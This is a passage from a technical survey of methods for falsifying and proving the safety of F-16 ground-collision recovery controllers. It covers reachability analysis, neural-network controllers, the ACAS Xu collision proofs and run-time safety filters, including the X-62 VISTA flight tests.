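No short list of extra variables makes the F-16's equations exactly linear, so FReaK fits an approximate linear model to simulated flights. In the competition, it used up to 20 extra functions of the state. FReaK then computes every state the linear model can reach, which is far easier than doing so for the original equations. An optimiser picks the path with the lowest robustness within that set, and FReaK runs the F-16 simulator from the same starting state. If the aircraft doesn't crash, FReaK adds the new flight to its data and fits the model again.

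Because the stand-in is only an approximation, a set that stays above the ground proves nothing about AeroBench. A crash in the simulator is still a valid counterexample, even if the stand-in that suggested it was poor. The F-16 result is weak evidence of how well these methods work, because the search found a crash on its first simulation and so hardly used its stand-in.

### Five uncertain quantities

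In *BEACON*, Yancosek and Baheri (2024) varied the starting altitude from 900 to 4,000 feet and the speed from 340 to 740 feet per second, in addition to the three angles. Their angle ranges match the misprinted ones from 2019, so every dive starts vertical or past vertical, and their results are not comparable with the competition's.

BEACON combines Bayesian optimisation with an evolutionary method called CMA-ES. It simulates 20 starts, keeps the five with the lowest robustness, and computes the mean and standard deviation of each quantity across them. Bayesian optimisation then chooses the next 20 starts from within one standard deviation of the mean. If the search stops improving, it moves to an unexplored part of the space.

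Yancosek and Baheri tested budgets of 100 to 500 simulations, running 150 tests at each budget. Between 84.2 and 89.9 percent of BEACON's simulations ended in a crash, compared with 77.3 to 81.4 percent for Bayesian optimisation alone. CMA-ES alone, which had no fixed budget, used 6,442 simulations, and 53.9 percent ended in a crash.

The altitude and speed ranges that Yancosek and Baheri use suggest that violations are easy to find, though they count the F-16 among the hard cases. By the point-mass formula, an F-16 in a vertical dive at 740 feet per second would lose about 3,800 feet even if it began a 5-g pull immediately. That is nearly the whole of the highest starting altitude. About 39 percent of their combinations of altitude and speed would end in a crash with no delay, and about 78 percent would if the delay and the roll took three seconds.

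A random search might therefore crash in half or more of its simulations. BEACON outperformed Bayesian optimisation at every budget, but most of the crashes were unavoidable. No controller limited to 5 g could have saved an aircraft that started at 900 feet, pointing straight down and travelling at 700 feet per second. A test of the recovery itself would have to exclude such starts.

### What a proof has to overcome

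ARCH-COMP has a separate category for tools that attempt proofs about nonlinear systems. According to *ARCH COMP19 Category Report Continuous and Hybrid Systems with Nonlinear Dynamics*, a tool receives the equations, a set of starting states and a set of unsafe states, and must prove that no unsafe state can occur within a given time. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) lists six problems in the category that year, two of which were hybrid systems, like the F-16 recovery.

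A complete proof of safety is impossible for the competition's F-16 ranges if even one of the reported crashes is real. A tool could at best prove most of the starting states safe and leave a band around the crashes undecided. The original cases have a similar limit, since the published controller reportedly fails somewhere in their range. It is more useful to ask how large a set of starting states a tool can prove safe, which depends on how much its computed sets grow.

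The altitude equation shows how they grow. With the wings level and no sideslip, it simplifies to

alt′ = V sin(θ − α)

where V is the airspeed, θ the pitch and α the angle of attack. Suppose that during the pull-up a set contains flights with pitch between −30 and −20 degrees and angle of attack between 5 and 15, and that the two rise together, so that θ − α is −35 degrees in every flight. At 540 feet per second, all of them are losing 310 feet per second.

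A tool that stores only the range of each variable loses the relationship between the variables. It has to allow for a flight with a pitch of −30 degrees and an angle of attack of 15 degrees, descending at 382 feet per second, and one with −20 and 5 degrees, descending at 228 feet per second, even though neither flight exists. After one second at these rates, the set is about 150 feet taller than it should be, and the recovery may have only a few hundred feet to spare.

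Better tools store slanted shapes that preserve links of this kind, but only approximately when the equations are nonlinear. The controller can add to the overestimate because it reacts to the angle of attack, the pitch rate and its own running totals. If the range computed for any of these is too wide, the range for the elevator angle becomes too wide as well, and that feeds back into the computed motion.

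The switch from rolling to pulling adds a different kind of error. If a dive that starts with 51 degrees of bank levels its wings half a second later than one that starts with 36, it is about 250 feet lower when its pull begins. The tool can follow many small groups of flights, each with its own switching time, or merge them into one large set. Separate groups multiply at every later switch and at every grid line in the tables. Merging limits the number of groups, but the merged set has to cover both early and late flights, and it includes many states between them that no flight reaches.

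Starting with smaller sets reduces both errors. This might be practical for the competition's problem, where squares a tenth of a degree wide would cover the roll and pitch ranges with 13,500 separate analyses. But Case 3W of the original challenge varies ten quantities, and cutting each range into just ten parts gives 10 billion pieces. Even then, each piece would cover a tenth of the 40-percent error in lift, which still allows a wide range of possible pull-ups.

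## Putting neural networks in control

Heidlauf and colleagues published conventional controllers in 2018. An engineer can read the modes and gains of these controllers and predict roughly what the aircraft will do. A neural-network controller computes its commands with layers of simple units. In a common design, each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training sets the weights, often thousands of them, and nobody can tell from reading them how the aircraft will respond in a dive.

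### The network and the aircraft together

Open-loop verification means proving something about the network alone. For a network that steers an aircraft away from others, a typical requirement is that the network commands a turn whenever another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The aircraft could still collide even if the network meets this requirement, because the turn might come too late or the network might cancel it a second later.

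Closed-loop verification covers the network and the aircraft together. In each round of reachability analysis, a tool has to find every command the network could issue for any state in the current set before computing the next set. At ten commands a second, a 15-second flight takes 150 rounds, and any overestimate of the set in one round widens the range of commands in the next. If each round made the set 3 percent too wide, it would be about 84 times too wide after 150 rounds.

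Computing the possible commands is hard in itself. Each unit is either on or off, so a network with 300 units has up to 2^300 combinations. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues note in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) that verifying a network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Tools can handle small networks because most units stay in one state when the set of inputs is small enough.

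### Disturbing a learned controller

Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, used a neural network to control the full 16-variable model. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries commands in simulation and adjusts the network's weights to raise the score it receives. The network had to level the aircraft and keep it within the model's limits. The flights began close to the example dive, at 3,272 to 3,636 feet, with the nose 65 to 73 degrees down and about 41 to 45 degrees of bank.

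They then took states from safe simulated flights, changed them slightly, as turbulence might, and continued the simulations. About 0.01 percent of the flights, or roughly four in 40,000, broke a limit when the changes were random, compared with 2.60 percent when they used Bayesian optimisation to choose the changes. Random testing alone would have made this controller look almost perfect. The higher figure isn't a failure rate to expect in service, because they used the optimisation to find changes that would break a limit. Not every failure was a crash, since the limits also covered airspeed, angle of attack, sideslip and two of the inner loop's running totals.

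As a defence, Xiong and colleagues used the failures to train a detector that classifies states as safe or unsafe. They also trained a second controller that takes over whenever the detector flags a state as unsafe. This prevented 96.4 percent of the failures. A repeat of the search against the protected controller found 96.69 percent fewer unsafe states.

Xiong and colleagues state that their defence gives no verifiable guarantee. There may be some disturbed states that no controller can recover from, and the detector learned only from failures found by earlier searches. A proof would also be harder than before, because it would have to cover three learned components and the switching between them.

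### Repairing the published recovery

In *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, Charles Dawson and Chuchu Fan reported that the published controller cannot keep the aircraft safe over the full range of starting conditions. They kept the original recovery logic and added a neural network that acts only below an altitude threshold. The network's weights and the threshold total about 1,800 adjustable parameters.

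Their method alternates between finding failures and repairing the design. It maintains ten candidate designs and ten dangerous starts, and scores each simulated flight with a cost J that rises as the aircraft gets closer to the ground. Each of its 100 rounds has three steps:

1. Adjust the designs to lower their average cost over the ten current starts.
2. Select the design that performs best.
3. Adjust the starts to raise that design's cost, while favouring starts that are likely to occur.

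The adjustments are partly random. If x is a design and y a start, the method draws them with probabilities proportional to

p₀(x) × exp(−average J over the current starts)

p₀(y) × exp(J for the selected design)

where p₀ expresses how plausible each design or start was beforehand. The randomness helps the ten starts to cover different kinds of failure instead of all converging on one. Dawson and Fan also used a version of the simulator that computes how the cost changes with each parameter, so the program can adjust all 1,800 numbers in a useful direction at once.

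Alternating matters because a repair can create new failures. A network trained on a fixed list of crashes might learn to avoid only those crashes and then crash from other starting states. Updating the list after every repair makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Dawson and Fan tested the finished design on 100,000 random starts. They presented the F-16 results only as a chart of costs and did not state how many flights crashed. Their discussion of the test focuses on other problems, such as drone formations and power grids. Even if no flights had crashed, the test could only have shown, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate was no more than three in 100,000 for starts drawn in the same way.

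Those starts are much lower and shallower than the published cases. The altitude averages 1,500 feet instead of 3,600, and the nose is on average 36 degrees down instead of 72, with a standard deviation of 22.5 degrees. At 540 feet per second, the point-mass formula gives a height loss of about 420 feet for a 5-g pull from the average dive, and more than 1,500 feet from dives steeper than about 74 degrees. Roughly one start in twenty is that steep, so if the aircraft flew at that speed, no network limited to 5 g could have saved them all. The test therefore gives little evidence of whether the repaired controller would survive the original dive cases.

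### A filter on the throttle

Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, chose a much easier problem. They trained a network to set the throttle in the engine model, where only airspeed and engine power vary and the aircraft stays in straight, level flight. The target speed was normally 500 feet per second, and each run lasted 60 seconds. The basic requirement was

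always[50, 60] (|V − target| / target ≤ 0.05)

so the speed V had to stay within 5 percent of the target for the last ten seconds. Training rewarded the network for tracking the speed closely without moving the throttle abruptly. It took place under normal conditions, and Beirami and Islam did not retrain the network for harder ones.

Beirami and Islam compared the network with and without each of two filters that can change its throttle command. The simple filter limits how far the throttle can move in one step. They call it an STL shield, but it never evaluates the requirement.

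The second filter predicts the consequences of each possible command. It forecasts the speed a tenth of a second ahead with a linear formula:

V̂ = aV + b·pow + cu + d

where u is the throttle setting. To learn how far the forecast might be wrong, the filter relies on conformal prediction, which calibrates error bounds on data that the predictor was not fitted to. Suppose there are 99 such errors, sorted by size. If a new error comes from the same source, it is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among them. The chance that it is no larger than the 70th is therefore at least 70 percent, whatever the distribution of the errors. Beirami and Islam used this 70 percent level.

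At each step, the filter repeats the forecast to look six steps ahead and computes the worst robustness within the error bounds. It then picks a throttle setting that keeps this value positive, or the least bad setting if none does.

Each controller made 20 runs in each of four conditions, with these success rates:

| Condition | Allowed speed error | Network alone | Simple filter | Conformal filter |
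|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 5%, last 10 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mild | 4%, last 8 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Moderate | 3%, last 6 s | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Strong | 2%, last 5 s | 60% | 75% | 95% |

The strong condition combined a different aerodynamic model, a cap on the throttle, sensor noise, delays, and a change of target speed partway through. The conformal filter met the requirement in 19 of 20 runs, the simple filter in 15, and the network alone in 12. The conformal filter's improvement over the network alone is probably real, since chance would produce so large a gap in its favor only about 1 percent of the time. Chance would produce its lead over the simple filter about 9 percent of the time, so 20 runs are too few to be confident that it is the better filter. With the conformal filter, the speed took 6.3 seconds to settle after the target dropped to 450 feet per second,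 compared with 2.3 seconds for the network alone.

Beirami and Islam's calibration doesn't support their description of the results as a strong probabilistic safety guarantee when conditions change. The 70 percent figure applies to the error of a single forecast, and only in nominal conditions like those of the calibration runs. Even in those conditions, if the errors in six successive forecasts were independent, at least one would exceed its bound 88 percent of the time. The method can widen the bounds to allow for changed conditions, but Beirami and Islam don't report doing so in these tests. The 95 percent success rate is therefore an experimental result. It also concerns speed in level flight, so it doesn't show whether the aircraft would hit the ground.

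### Bak and the collision avoidance networks

Bak attempted a full closed-loop proof for a different system, ACAS Xu, which advises turns to keep unmanned aircraft from colliding with other aircraft. Its early design used a huge table of rules, which engineers compressed into 45 small neural networks. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that an aircraft following the networks' advice would never come within 500 feet horizontally of another aircraft at the same altitude.

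They avoided analysing the networks' layers by rounding the inputs. All states that round to the same values receive the same command, so a single run of the network covers them all. Their program worked backwards from every possible collision, one second at a time, keeping only the earlier states in which the network would have issued the command that led to the collision. If any chain of these states reached back to a point where the aircraft were out of range of each other, a collision was possible from an ordinary start. If every chain ended before that point, the system with rounded inputs was safe.

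The aircraft dynamics were deliberately simple. Both aircraft flew at constant speed, the intruder flew straight, and the other aircraft turned instantly at 0, 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. This is the Dubins model that Bak and his co-authors had complained about in 2018. It makes the equations linear within each one-second step, so the program could compute the earlier states exactly. A collision found under such favourable assumptions is a serious problem for the networks, but we could conclude much less about a real aircraft from a proof of safety, because a real aircraft has to roll before it can turn.

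The program found collisions within a minute, and they also occurred with the original, unrounded inputs. In the most worrying case, an intruder was approaching from behind and the other aircraft was already moving clear of its path when the network commanded a turn back into it. Random simulation would rarely find such failures. On average, 1.5 million simulations found 17 collisions when the two aircraft were at the same altitude and 0.07 when they started at different altitudes and were converging.

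Bak and Tran obtained proofs for narrower ranges of speed. One, with the aircraft's own speed between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. Just below that range, at 964 feet per second, they found another collision when using the original inputs. A second proof, with the aircraft's speed fixed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185, took about a minute. Both proofs apply only to the version with rounded inputs, so they would be useful only to an operator who flew that version.

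The same method would be hard to use on the F-16. The network that Xiong and colleagues trained has eight inputs, and rounding each to just 20 values would give 25.6 billion combinations. The F-16's equations also remain nonlinear when the command is fixed, so the program could not compute the earlier states exactly.

ARCH-COMP, the competition whose falsification results appear above, has a separate category for neural-network controllers, but its 12 problems, the same in 2024 and 2025, did not include the F-16 model. The problem closest to the F-16, Airplane, has 12 variables, but it sets the mass and gravity to 1 and lets the network choose the forces directly, so it has no wing, engine or control-surface data. One of the five tools in 2025, CORA, found an Airplane flight that broke the requirement. CORA also proved, in 30 seconds, that a network would bring a 12-variable quadrotor to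 its target altitude. The F-16's look-up tables and mode switches are therefore probably a bigger obstacle than its number of variables. According to *ARCH26* (2026), the workshop's list of abstracts, four tools took part in the 2026 edition, again with 12 problems.

### Checking commands in flight

With run-time assurance, a monitor checks the network's commands during operation and overrides or adjusts them when safety is at risk, so the network itself does not have to be proven safe. The real F-16 ground collision system monitors a human pilot in the same way. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022), Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues studied what safety constraints such a monitor should enforce on military autopilots trained by reinforcement learning.

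The monitor's task is much easier than proving safety in advance, because the aircraft is in only one state at a time. If the model is exact and the sensors are perfect, a single simulation from that state shows whether a plan is safe. For the dive, the monitor would simulate the recovery from the state the next command leads to, and take over if the recovery no longer cleared the ground. With uncertain measurements, it would need reachability analysis again, but only for a small set of states around the current one.

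Bak and four colleagues at Stony Brook applied this idea to groups of simulated F-16s in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. Every two seconds, an autopilot proposes a command for each aircraft. The ACAS Xu networks extend these commands into a plan that ends with all the aircraft flying away from each other, and the monitor simulates it. If the plan is safe throughout, the monitor stores it and carries out its first step. Otherwise, it continues with the last plan that passed. In the first stored plan, the aircraft circle forever without meeting. The monitor therefore always has a checked plan to follow, even if both the autopilot and the networks are wrong.

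In a test with three aircraft controlled by the networks alone, two passed 175 feet apart. When the monitor enforced a minimum of 1,500 feet, the closest distance was 1,602 feet with three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet with 15. That six-inch margin is enough in a simulation where the monitor's model matches the aircraft exactly, but a real monitor would need a larger margin to allow for errors in the model. It would also need to run fast enough. On a laptop, the simulation ran 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. At that speed, a monitor simulating 15 aircraft one after another could check only about seven seconds of flight in each two-second interval.

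Experiments like these require researchers to swap controllers and monitors in and out of the same simulated aircraft. Galois' *CSAF*, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, is a software framework for doing this. Each controller, subsystem and aircraft model is a separate component, written in Python or C, that exchanges messages with the others. One of the framework's examples is the F-16 with a ground collision avoidance autopilot. The framework makes a controller easier to test and analyse but does not itself make it safe. Development appears to have stopped, since *Control Systems Analysis Framework (CSAF)*, an undated listing of the code, shows no changes for more than three years.

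### Flights on the VISTA F-16

A run-time safety filter has also flown on a real aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for experiments with flight-control software. A human pilot, not a neural network, flew the aircraft and deliberately tried to break the limits the filter enforced.

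The filter, named Guardrails, mixes the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, with λ = exp(−β × max(0, h))

Guardrails repeatedly simulates the backup manoeuvre from the current state, and h is the smallest safety margin it finds. When the aircraft is far from a limit, λ is close to zero and the pilot has almost full control, but λ rises to 1 at the limit, where the backup takes over completely. The constant β sets how early the filter starts to act. If β gave the backup half the control at a margin of 100 feet, for example, the backup would have a quarter at 200 feet and almost none at 1,000.

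Over five flights, the team completed 14 test points, which combined limits on altitude, position and load. The altitude limits were a ceiling at 22,700 feet and an artificial floor at 18,700 feet, set high enough that a failure would not have sent the aircraft into the ground. The aircraft stayed within these limits and out of the forbidden airspace. The load on the pilot exceeded its 4-g limit by fractions of a g, because the real aircraft's response was more complicated than the one in the filter's model. The aircraft also bobbed up and down slightly when the pilot kept pushing towards the floor.

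Singletary and colleagues' mathematical guarantee for the filter applies only to a simplified model with eight variables. That model treats the aircraft as a point mass with no angle of attack, and leaves out much of what makes AeroBench difficult. The backup turn also assumes that the aircraft is upright and can hold its altitude, so it would not help in a 72-degree dive. The flights show that a filter of this kind can work on a real F-16 despite errors in its model, but they don't prove anything about AeroBench. There were also few of them. Even if the trials were independent, 14 successes in 14 would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 19 percent.
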